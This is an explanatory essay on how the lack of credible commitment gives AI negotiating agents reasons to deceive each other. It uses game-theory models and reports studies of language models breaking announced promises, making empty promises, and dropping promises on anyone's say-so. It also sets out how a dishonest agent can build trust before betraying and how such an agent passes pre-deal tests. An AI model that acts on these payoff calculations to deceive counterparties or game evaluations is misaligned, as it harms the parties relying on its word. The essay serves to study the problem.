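# How the lack of credible commitment gives AI agents reasons to deceive and manipulate each other

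## What a credible commitment is and why AI agents seldom have one

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, making payments, booking services and calling other programs. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. As firms and private users hand agents more of their buying, selling and scheduling, the agents meet as counterparties, on opposite sides of a negotiation or agreement. One agent often has to act first, relying on what the other has announced. For example, a purchasing agent pays in advance because the seller's agent has promised delivery by Friday.

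Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, treats the old question of whether to act on such an announcement as a commitment problem, as do economics, law and the study of war. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises. They stress that it can prevent cooperation even between parties who know everything about each other, so better communication alone would not help them. Some scholars they cite argue that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or the means to commit.

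If nothing holds an agent to its word, announcing one thing and doing another can be its most profitable option. A program that pursues its principal's interests then has a reason to deceive.

### The terms

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that departing from it would be impossible or would leave the agent worse off. The commitment is credible when the other parties believe that the agent will carry it out. Because commitment depends on the agent's options and credibility depends on other parties' beliefs, an agent can have either without the other. An agent that puts up a deposit without telling anyone has made a commitment, but it doesn't help the agent negotiate. People may also trust a fluent agent that has put up no deposit. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft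 commitments, such as a penalty that makes one option less attractive, from hard ones, which remove an option, as when an invading army burns its boats and can no longer retreat.

Much of what agents tell each other in a negotiation is not binding. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, does not bind the sender, and cannot be checked by the receiver when it arrives. "My client will not go above 400" is cheap talk, and so is "we will deliver by Friday" if no contract backs it. Cheap talk can still be useful. Two drivers who want to avoid a collision, for example, have good reason to signal truthfully which side they will pass on. Dafoe and colleagues explain that such messages generally work better the more closely the parties' interests agree, and that when interests conflict completely, the receiver does better to ignore any message the sender wants to get across. In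 most negotiations, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Deception means intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief. A false statement is the obvious way to do this, but silence or a misleading act can also deceive, and Hammond and colleagues likewise count any action designed to mislead. For software, "intentionally" can be taken to mean that the agent sends a message because the resulting false belief would serve its goal, and would otherwise have sent a different message. Manipulation is broader and means steering another agent's choice by covert or unfair influence, with or without a false statement. For example, an agent might flood its counterparty with messages about a real deadline so that the counterparty has no time to compare offers.

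### A dinner for five

The Diner's Dilemma is a game that shows the effect of lacking a credible commitment. Several diners agree to split the bill equally, and then each orders an expensive or a cheap dish. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to test language models. In its version, the expensive dish costs 8 and gives its eater enjoyment worth 10, while the cheap dish costs 2 and gives enjoyment worth 5. A diner's payoff is the enjoyment minus an equal share of the total bill. Someone eating alone would choose the cheap dish, for a payoff of 5 − 2 = 3 rather than 10 − 8 = 2.

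Now put five agents at the table. If all five order cheap, the bill comes to 10, each pays 2, and each is left with 3. If all five order expensive, the bill comes to 40, each pays 8, and each is left with 2. If one orders expensive while the other four stay with cheap, the bill is 16 and everybody pays 3.2. The one who broke ranks comes away with 6.8 and the others with 1.8. The full set of payoffs for a single agent looks like this:

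| Other agents who order expensive | Payoff from ordering cheap | Payoff from ordering expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 2.0 |

In every row, the expensive dish gives the eater a payoff 3.8 higher than the cheaper one does. Switching to it raises the eater's enjoyment by 5 and the bill by 6, but the eater pays only a fifth of that 6, which is 1.2, and the other four pay the remaining 4.8. Each switch therefore gains the switcher 3.8 but lowers the table's total payoff by 1. The game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone, is for all five to order the expensive dish. Each then gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if everyone had ordered the cheaper dish.

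Suppose each agent first announces "cheap" and then orders in private. The announcements are cheap talk, so they don't change the numbers in the table. An agent's deviation gain is what it earns by breaking its announcement while all the others keep theirs, minus what it earns by keeping its own, which here is 6.8 − 3 = 3.8. Shi and colleagues compute the same quantity for an agent's best available deviation and call it the deception incentive. In their notation it is Γᵢ(a) = maxₓ uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a), where a is the list of everyone's announcements, a₋ᵢ the announcements of everyone except agent i, x any action agent i might take, and uᵢ its payoff. Whenever Γᵢ is above zero, the agent can profit by promising one thing and doing another if the others keep their announcements. In the dinner, each agent would most like to persuade the other four to order cheap and then order expensive itself.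 This works only if the others believe its announcement, and they have little reason to if they have worked through the same table.

Binding promises change the outcome, but binding a single diner is not enough. If one agent bound itself to the cheap dish and the other four stayed free, each of the four would still gain 3.8 by ordering the expensive one, and the bound agent would end up with −1.8, worse than if it had stayed at home. The agents need either a conditional promise ("cheap, if and only if the rest are bound to cheap as well") or an arrangement that binds all five. Dafoe and colleagues likewise argue that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player version of the dinner, a conditional commitment by one player solves the problem but an unconditional one does not. The penalty for breaking a promise can be modest. A fine of 4 would reduce the cheat's payoff from 6.8 to 2.8, less than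 the 3 it would get by keeping its word. An agent would then have no reason to promise falsely that it will order cheap, because it could no longer profit from breaking the promise.

### When a broken promise is not a lie

An agent that says it will order the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one has broken a promise, but it has lied only if it meant to mislead when it spoke. It may have fully intended to order the cheap dish, then recalculated when the waiter arrived and changed its mind.

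The experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how easily a broken promise can be confused with an insincere one. They label every mismatch between the announced and the actual action a lie. But they wrote the announcements themselves and assigned them to the models, so that every model would face the same openings. The models could choose only whether to keep these promises, so they had no chance to make them insincerely. Shi and colleagues then had another language model grade the reasons given with 20,428 broken promises, on a scale from no mention of the announcement to explicit reasoning about privacy or about what the others might do. For most of the tested models, the majority of cases scored at the low end, and the researchers conclude that the typical failure looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoff than deliberate deceit. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The prompt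 asked for an action and brief reasoning, and a model may have considered the promise without mentioning it in a short explanation. Shi and colleagues themselves caution that their method cannot detect reasoning that the models don't write down.

Some promises also fail because the speaker could never have kept them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies these promises and sorts them by cause. The agent may lack the tool or memory that the promise needs, or it may not be running at the promised time. In many deployments, a chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" cannot do so because it will not run again until the user writes. A promise may also depend on a third party over whom the agent has no authority, as in "a colleague will call you back". This last cause matters for negotiation, because an agent may promise that its principal will pay without having any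 authority over the principal's account.

Tang and colleagues gave several models 293 requests to do something later. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, four smaller open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have done the task in 45.9% of their responses. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%, though it also judged all the responses, including its own. A chatbot has nothing to gain from falsely promising a user a reminder, so the result is weak evidence about deceit between bargaining agents. But it shows that a weaker model's promise can be empty without anyone intending to mislead.

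Others can also get an agent to drop its promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports tests in a scripted workplace chat. An agent had promised something to one participant, the creditor, and various participants then told it to drop the promise. The smaller models kept a promise even after the creditor released them from it. Larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a dropped promise when a bystander told them to.

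The party that relied on the promise loses the same amount in all these cases, but the cases need different remedies. A penalty deters an agent that weighs its gains, but it does not help when an agent lacks a scheduler or has mistaken a stranger's message for a release from the promise.

### What stands behind a person's promise

People break their word too, but they trade with strangers every day because most human promises are backed by more than the promiser's word. Courts enforce contracts. Dafoe and colleagues also point to state-backed currency, credit cards and consumer-protection rules, which each address a particular fear, such as that the buyer will not pay or that the goods will be faulty. Reputation works as collateral because a trader with a good name stands to lose it by cheating, even in a deal with someone it will never meet again.

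Repeated dealings between the same parties have a similar effect. Suppose the five agents dine together repeatedly, and after one betrayal everyone orders the expensive meal at every later dinner. An agent that cheats gains 3.8 once, then receives 2 per dinner instead of 3, so four further dinners wipe out the gain. If each dinner might be the last, an agent benefits from keeping its word only when the chance of another dinner is at least 3.8/4.8, or about 79%. So repetition supports honesty when the parties expect to meet often, recognise each other, and remember what happened.

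Emotion can also make a commitment credible, though less obviously. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people regularly refuse offers they find insulting, and a proposer who expects this offers more. The threat to refuse is credible because people share the temper that would make them carry it out and can often see it in one another's faces.

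### What weakens an AI agent's word

AI agents start with few of these supports. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to earn little trust by default, from people or from each other, because they can persuade, deceive and hide what they do, and because they operate at a distance for deployers who can easily create or destroy them.

Reputation is the first safeguard to weaken, because it disciplines an agent only if the agent cannot abandon it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as a stock of capital that combines how good an agent's ratings are with how long a record supports them. A better and longer record attracts more business. At each point the agent either serves its customers honestly, which takes effort, or seizes part of the value they have entrusted to it and starts again from a worse position. The agent does better by staying honest as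 long as what it could seize is worth less than the future business it would lose plus the direct cost of re-entering the market and any fine. Cheap re-entry reduces that loss. A good reputation gives the agent more to lose but also more to seize, because customers entrust more money to an agent with an excellent record. A conventional firm that cheats may face lawsuits, contractual sanctions and exclusion from the platforms where it sells, whereas whoever controls an anonymous agent can retire its name and register a new one.

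That argument is theoretical, and the evidence from live markets so far bears on only part of it. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard from 2025 that gives AI agents public registries of identity and reputation on Ethereum, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined these registries on three blockchains and found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. On all three, it also found widespread manipulation of ratings by operators posing as many independent reviewers (a Sybil attack). This manipulation makes a good record a less reliable sign of good conduct, but it is not evidence that agents cheat and return under new names, which is the behaviour that Gatta and colleagues model.

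Copying makes the identity problem worse. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that an operator can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and that the methods for proving that one account belongs to one human being, which rely on biometrics or social ties, do not work for software. No current standard guarantees that two agents on a register are distinct. Copying also makes it harder to tell who made a promise. If ten copies of an agent are running and one makes a promise, it is unclear whether the other nine have to keep it.

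Repeated dealings restrain a cheat only if the injured party remembers the cheating, and an honest agent can keep last week's promise only if some record of it survives. Many language-model agents carry nothing from one session to the next unless the deployer adds a memory store, and Tang and colleagues note that deployers almost never tell the model whether it will run again. In the repeated dinner, four agents without memory would order the cheap meal again the next evening, unaware that the agent beside them had just exploited them.

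An agent's principal can also undo the agent's commitments. Before the agent fulfils a promise, the principal can rewrite its instructions or replace the underlying model, while its name and ratings stay the same. Nobody can change another person's intentions overnight in this way. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that the classical algorithms for computing reputation in open networks assume fairly stable participants and do not directly deal with replaced code or with agents that change over time. A spotless record may therefore describe a program that has since been replaced. Writing the terms of a deal into the agent's instructions does not help much either. As *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) puts it, instructions, policies and contract terms are text, and text cannot make an agent comply. Training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

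Some of this reversibility is deliberate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with outsiders, recommends that agents get their principal's explicit approval before any irreversible or high-value transaction, and that platforms give the parties a set period in which to cancel. Both are sensible protections in case an agent makes a mistake or is defrauded. But they also mean that an agent's agreement to such a transaction isn't binding until a human confirms it, so the counterparty still has to trust the principal.

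A counterparty can learn little about what a present-day AI agent will do by looking inside it, because the agent's behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers that even its makers can interpret only in part. Early writing on AI often imagined programs that would read one another's source code and cooperate on that basis, but Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual transparency between agents was promising in theory and had no practical applications yet. They also warn that a deployer may claim to run one kind of agent while running another. The agent's outward manner is no substitute. A language model can write indignant text as easily as any other text, so its indignation lacks the hard-to-fake quality that makes a human face informative. If the results of Shi and colleagues hold up more widely, an agent that is breaking a promise often does not mention this in its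 stated reasons.

The last weakness is that an agent has nothing of its own to forfeit. By default it owns no money, cannot go to prison, and has no career to ruin. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law might give agents. A thin identity ties each agent to a human who can answer for it. A thick identity would identify the agent itself as an entity with stable goals, so that the law could give it incentives directly. The paper argues that thin identity will solve only a small share of the problem, and compares relying on it alone to holding only the employer responsible for an employee's violent crime. This argument assumes that agents pursue their own goals in ways their principals cannot foresee. If an agent does roughly what its principal wants, and the counterparty knows who that principal is, the principal's assets can back the agent's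 promise, much as a shop stands behind what its cashier tells a customer. The first priority is therefore to secure the link between agent and principal, which anonymous registration cuts.

### The view that software could commit better than people

Several of these weaknesses come from how people currently deploy agents, and there is a serious case that software will eventually bind itself more firmly than any human can. Hammond and colleagues point out that a person who has read a confidential document cannot unlearn it and may leak it years later, on purpose or by accident. An AI system credibly committed to erasing what it has seen could inspect a trade secret for a buyer, report whether it is worth the price, and retain nothing. They add that an agent can itself serve as a commitment device, by acting on conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract to spell out.

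The ease of copying an AI agent can also help make its commitments credible. Its owner can let a counterparty run the same program through many trial situations before they deal, including some in which betrayal would pay. No one can test a human negotiator this way. But the counterparty can trust the results only as far as it can be sure that the program it tested is the one that will later act, and that it will behave the same way when the stakes are real, so the problems of replacement and opacity remain.

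Other proposals do not depend on the agent's character. Dafoe and colleagues anticipated in 2020 that cryptography, trusted hardware and contracts written as self-executing code would let parties delegate increasingly elaborate commitments to machines without a central authority. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* takes the idea furthest. It requires an agent to prove that an action satisfies the contract before the action can take effect, and the agent cannot bypass this check. At the dinner, the kitchen would refuse any expensive order from diners who had committed to cheap ones, and it would no longer matter whether the diners were trustworthy. But the check covers only the actions that the contract protects, so it would not stop a diner from misstating its budget when the group chose the restaurant.

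Most of these are still designs, and few agents in use have anything like them. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents able to commit were not yet widespread. More than a year later, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still lists mechanisms for enforceable promises between agents among the things builders of shared infrastructure should provide.

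## How false promises arise when agreements cannot be enforced

The dinner for five is an example of a two-stage game. First, every agent publicly announces what it will do. Then each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses an action. The payoffs depend only on the actions, so an agent is not penalized for acting against its announcement. Shi and colleagues put language models into six games with this structure.

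The deviation gain, which was 3.8 at the dinner, measures the temptation an agent faces at the second stage. It varies across four other games that Shi and colleagues used. In the public-goods game, each agent has 5 tokens and puts any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In the fishing game, each agent catches up to 5 fish, but if five agents together catch more than 15, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. In the volunteering game, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, each agent gets −5. In the joint project, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. The table gives the gain for one agent in a group of five.

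| What all five announce | Payoff from keeping the promise | Best payoff from breaking it | Deviation gain | Effect on each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner: cheap dish | 3 | 6.8 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Public goods: 5 tokens | 7.5 | 11 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Fishing: 2 fish | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Volunteering: yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fishing: 3 fish | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Joint project: effort 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 | −3 |

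The two fishing rows have the same rules and differ only in what the agents announced. If everyone promises 2 fish, the total catch is below the lake's limit, and one agent can take 5 without hurting anyone. If everyone promises 3, the catch is exactly at the limit, and one extra fish would ruin every agent, including the one that took it. The terms of an agreement can therefore determine whether anyone is tempted to break it.

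The deviation gain is also calculated as if everyone else will keep their word, so it can mislead an agent that relies on it. In the volunteering game, each agent gains 1 by staying home if the other four turn up. If all five reason this way, nobody volunteers and each gets −5.

### Two tests for a promise

A counterparty should doubt a promise if the agent making it would gain by breaking it, but the lack of such a gain isn't enough to make the promise trustworthy. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why with two tests.

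A promise is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by keeping it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Let u(x, y) be the speaker's payoff when the speaker does x and the listener does y, and let r(a) be the listener's best reply to a speaker who does a. The promise "I will do a" is self-committing if u(a, r(a)) ≥ u(x, r(a)) for every alternative x. It is self-signalling if a speaker who intends a wants to be believed, and a speaker who intends some other x gains nothing when the listener believes the promise instead of the truth, so u(x, r(x)) ≥ u(x, r(a)).

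Some promises pass both tests easily. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together but are driving in separate cars. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at the same good restaurant and 0 if they go to different ones. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too. If she were going elsewhere, sending him to the second restaurant would leave her eating alone. She has no reason to lie, so her remark is enough to coordinate them even though it isn't binding.

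In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin use the example of a joint enterprise in which each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Suppose Susan promises to work hard. If Roberto believes her and works hard, she gets 8 by slacking but only 7 by keeping her promise, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling because she gets 2 more if he works hard, whether she plans to work or slack, and so has a reason to make the promise either way. The promise to order a cheap meal at the dinner fails both tests for the same reasons.

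Robert Aumann's example in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) passes one test and fails the other. Two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0, and the other gets 8 because there is no competition for the rabbits.

Suppose a hunter, Artemis, promises another, Calliope, that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the deviation gain is −1 and the promise is self-committing. But suppose Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits and 8 if Calliope hunts stag, so she still wants Calliope to believe the promise. Because Artemis would say "stag" whatever she planned to do, Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from hearing it.

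Calliope has a lot to lose by trusting Artemis. If she thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits. Hunting stag is better only if p is above 7/8. She therefore needs to be nearly certain that Artemis will hunt stag, even though neither of them wants to break an agreement that the other will keep.

The same problem arises between self-driving cars. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, one car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and a second car will make room only if the first moves on instead of staying in the second car's lane. If the first car needs an exit on the far side, it will keep its promise to move on. But a car that planned to stay in that lane would make the same promise.

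### Do people believe such promises?

Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help the hunters. They compared the hunters to two rival firms that agree to restrict output and to return to normal competition if either cheats. If enough future profit is at stake, each firm does best to keep the agreement as long as the other does. But even a firm that plans to cheat would like its rival to cut output for one period, so the proposal is not self-signalling. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin judge that experiments generally support this caution.

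Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the stag hunt on students in Barcelona. In each round, one player sent a written message stating an intended action, and then both chose. Partners were anonymous and changed from round to round. In the version with Aumann's payoffs, multiplied by ten, senders promised "stag" in 89 of 90 pairings, and both players then hunted stag in 77 of those 89. In sessions without messages, both hunted stag 17% of the time. The promise was clearly informative, even though a sender who planned to hunt rabbit would have had just as much reason to make it.

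An earlier experiment, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), found results closer to Aumann's view, with agreements proving fragile when each player cared which action the other chose. According to Charness, its players announced the cooperative action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. The payoffs differed from those in the Barcelona test, but in both games a player needed to be 7/8 confident that the other would cooperate before cooperating was worthwhile, so the risk of trusting does not explain why the results differed. They might differ because both players sent messages in the earlier experiment and only one did in Barcelona.

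The order of decisions also seems to matter. The economist Joseph Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker chooses an action before choosing the message, and less clear if the message comes first. When Charness had senders choose their action before writing, behaviour moved towards Aumann's prediction. A person who says "stag" first may then feel drawn to hunt stag. A counterparty usually cannot see whether an AI agent chose its action before or after writing the message, so it is safer to assume that the agent chose its action first.

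### Rational listeners ignore worthless promises

The claim that agents deceive each other because they cannot make binding commitments faces a serious objection. If everyone knows that an agent would gain by breaking its promise, rational listeners will ignore the promise and nobody will be deceived.

When two parties have directly opposed interests, the receiver of a message learns nothing from it in equilibrium and disregards it. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) gives a short proof. If a message did reveal something about what the sender was going to do, the receiver would use the information to do better, and the sender would do worse, since one side's gain is the other's loss. The sender would therefore prefer a message that revealed nothing. Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin point out that one exists in every game of cheap talk, though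 they think it absurd to expect babbling between people who share a language and have no reason to lie.

Profiting from a false promise is also harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because even a listener who believes the promise has no selfish reason to cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating. In Charness's version of this game, 79% of senders promised to cooperate. In 59 of the 71 cases with such a promise, both players then defected, so most of the promises were lies that gained the sender nothing.

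A prepaid order is a better model of deception, because the listener's best action depends on what it believes. Suppose a buyer's agent values some goods at 10 and must pay 6 in advance, and supplying them costs the seller 4. If the seller delivers, the buyer gains 4 and the seller gains 2. If the seller takes the money and sends nothing, the buyer loses 6 and the seller gains 6, which is 4 more than it gains by delivering (its deviation gain). The buyer should pay only if it thinks the probability of delivery, p, is above 60%, because only then does its expected gain, 4p, exceed its expected loss, 6(1 − p).

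If the buyer knows that this seller cares only about money and that nothing forces it to keep its promise, the buyer sets p to zero and keeps its 6. No one holds a false belief, but the parties lose a trade that would have gained the buyer 4 and the seller 2. An honest seller may also lose its sale if the buyer cannot tell it from a dishonest one, because both would make the same promise.

The objection therefore holds where everyone knows what everyone else wants and works through the consequences, and the harm there is failed cooperation. But Crawford stresses that equilibrium requires much more than each party choosing sensibly given its beliefs. Each party must also predict the others' strategies correctly. An agent dealing with a stranger for the first time may reason well from a wrong guess about the stranger's strategy. Crawford notes that in practice deception is common and often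 succeeds, even between declared enemies.

### Deception needs someone who believes

To deceive a partner, an agent needs both a reason to lie and a listener who will act on the lie. Listeners do so either because they take messages at face value or because they cannot tell honest speakers from dishonest ones.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models deception when some players reason imperfectly, for example by taking messages at face value, and rational players take this into account. The motivating example is the Allied landing in France in 1944. The Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack at Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In some of the model's main cases, rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves.

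Imperfect reasoners can be deceived even when they are suspicious. In his 2019 lecture, Crawford tells a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Cao Cao flees from his enemy Kongming and must choose between an easy main road and the difficult Huarong Road. Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. The fires truthfully signaled Kongming's position, and they misled Cao Cao because he expected a lie. An AI agent that could predict its counterparty's suspicions could deceive in the same way, so a rule that forbade only false statements would not stop it.

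The value of a false promise depends on how many partners act on it. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a share q of possible partners believe a promise to cooperate and cooperate in return, and the rest always defect. An agent that only maximised its payoff would defect to get the 5, so the believers must have another reason to cooperate. Their designers might have told them to cooperate with anyone who promises to. Farrell and Rabin note that, in experiments with moderate stakes, many people seem to want to cooperate if the other player does.

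An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects gets 5 from each agent that believes it and 1 from everyone else. If q is the share of agents that believe it, its average payoff is 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. If it announces that it will defect, nobody cooperates with it, and it gets 1. If it promises to cooperate and does, it gets 3 from each believer and 0 from everyone else, which averages 3q.

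| Share q who believe | Announces defection and defects | Promises and cooperates | Promises and defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A false promise earns 4q more than open defection, where q is the share of partners who believe it. It is therefore worth making whenever 4q exceeds the deterrent to lying, which might be a fine, lost future business, or a reluctance to lie that training has given the agent. If there is no deterrent, the false promise earns more as long as some partners believe it. If only one partner in a hundred does, the average extra gain is 0.04 per encounter, but an agent that deals with 10,000 partners would still gain about 400. If nobody believes it, the false promise earns the same as open defection, so the agent loses nothing by trying. This may be why the senders in Charness's experiment kept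 making false promises at nearly the same rate through all ten rounds, though almost nobody acted on them.

Penalizing lies does not always produce cooperation. A false promise earns 1 + q more than a kept one, so an agent keeps its promise only if the penalty for lying is greater than 1 + q. At q = 1, this threshold is 2, which is the gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates (5 − 3). But if fewer than a third of partners are believers, a kept promise earns less than 1, and the agent does better to announce that it will defect. The penalty would then make the agent honest about its intentions without making it cooperate.

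Liars also tend to reduce the number of believers. A believer that meets a liar gets 0 when it could have had 1, and it may stop believing if it remembers this. A steady supply of new agents would keep q above zero, as would agents that keep no memory between sessions.

### Fully rational victims

A listener that makes no mistakes can still lose to a liar if it does not know what kind of partner it has. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain.

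In the prepaid order, suppose that 70% of sellers always deliver, the other 30% keep the money without delivering whenever that earns them more, and both kinds make the same promise. The buyer needs to be at least 60% confident of delivery, so it pays. It gains 4 in 70% of trades and loses 6 in the other 30%, for an average profit of 1. The buyer judges the odds correctly and is right to trade, but it still acts on a false promise from each dishonest seller. Without honest sellers, no buyer would pay in advance, and these false promises would fail. If only half of sellers were honest, a buyer with no other information would refuse them all.

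Honest and dishonest sellers say the same thing, so a buyer can't tell them apart by their words. In Sobel's models, an agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, by repeatedly giving accurate information or performing useful services. This gives parties a reason to maintain long-term arrangements without binding contracts. It also gives a dishonest agent a reason to imitate an honest one until it would gain more from betrayal than from keeping the other party's trust.

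### Why betrayal may come late

Suppose a seller expects four orders from the same buyer, of sizes 1, 2, 10 and 2, where an order of size 10 has ten times the value, price and cost of the prepaid order above. The seller earns 2 per unit by delivering and 6 per unit by taking the money. Once it cheats, the buyer never orders again. The seller's total then depends on when it cheats:

| When the seller cheats | Total earned |
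|---|---|
| First order (size 1) | 6 |
| Second order (size 2) | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| Third order (size 10) | 2 + 4 + 60 = 66 |
| Fourth order (size 2) | 2 + 4 + 20 + 12 = 38 |
| Never | 30 |

The seller profits most by delivering the two small orders and then stealing the payment for the large one. It need not have planned this from the start. If, at each order, it compares what it could take now with what continued trust would bring, it will deliver twice and then cheat. The early deliveries were genuine, and the buyer profited from them. As Gatta and colleagues found for reputation in general, a good record gives an agent more to lose but also leads others to entrust it with more.

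The buyer in this example keeps paying until it loses. A buyer that expects the scheme learns nothing from the two small deliveries, because honest and dishonest sellers both make them. If it was 70% confident at the start that the seller was honest, it is still 70% confident when the large order arrives. That is enough to justify paying, and it loses 60 three times in ten. If it started at 50%, it refuses the large order despite the clean record.

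That refusal changes what the dishonest sellers do. If waiting no longer leads to a large payment, some of them will cheat on small orders and lose their clean records. A clean record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that this happens. Suppose that 50 of 100 sellers are honest and that a third of the 50 dishonest ones, about 17, cheat early. The 50 honest sellers and about 33 dishonest ones still have clean records, so the chance that a seller with a clean record is honest has risen to 60%, just enough for a buyer to consider paying.

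This depends on the buyer being uncertain about the seller's motives. If the buyer knew that the seller cared only about money, and both knew which order was the last, the buyer would refuse to pay for that order, since the seller would have no future business to protect. The seller would then gain nothing by delivering the order before it, so the buyer would refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that even a small doubt about a player's payoffs can prevent this chain of refusals and make a reputation worth building early on.

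The same reasoning limits what a counterparty can learn by testing an AI agent before trusting it. If an agent would gain less by cheating in the test than from the business it could win by passing, an honest agent and a patient dishonest one will both pass. The test distinguishes them only if the dishonest agent would gain more by cheating during the test than by waiting, or if it does not realise that larger orders may follow.

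## Why agents hide information from a party that cannot bind itself

Besides making promises about their future conduct, negotiating agents tell each other facts, such as how much a buyer can pay or how much work a job needs. Sharing this information honestly would often help both sides find a better deal. But an agent may withhold it if the listener cannot commit to not using it against the agent, or if the agent cannot commit to telling the truth.

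### A listener that exploits what it learns

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a buyer and a seller in a long-term relationship where only the buyer knows how much the service is worth to it. The seller learns something about that value from each purchase, and the parties may be unable to commit not to exploit this information.

For example, a buyer's agent wants to rent a server in each of two periods. Each period's use is worth 10 to half of all buyers and 6 to the other half. The seller has no costs and cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart. It asks 8 in the first period. Only a high-value buyer would pay that, so if the agent rents, the seller asks 10 in the second period. If the agent refuses, the seller asks 6, because a certain sale at 6 is worth more than a sale at 10 that is at most 50% likely. The table shows what a high-value buyer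 gains.

| High-value buyer's choice | Seller free to change its price | Seller bound to 8 in both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Refuse, then buy in the second period | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

If the seller can change its price, the high-value buyer does better by going without a server for one period and posing as a low-value buyer. The buyer says nothing false, and a seller that understands the game isn't fooled, since it expects both kinds of buyer to refuse. But the server sits idle for that period, even though half of all buyers would have paid 8 for it. If the seller could commit to a price of 8 for both periods, the high-value buyer would rent at once.

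An agent that reveals it can pay more or do more faces worse terms from then on, so it hides that ability. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A worker who expects that finishing early will lead to a higher quota has the same reason to slow down.

Changing the opening price does not solve the problem. A high-value buyer that reveals itself must gain at least the 4 it could get by posing as a low-value buyer, so the opening price can be at most 6. But at 6 the low-value buyer accepts too, so the purchase does not reveal which type the buyer is. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found the same pattern when one party sets another's incentives without knowing its ability and revises them later. In their model, no first-period scheme leads agents of every ability to reveal their ability, and many agents of different ability behave alike.

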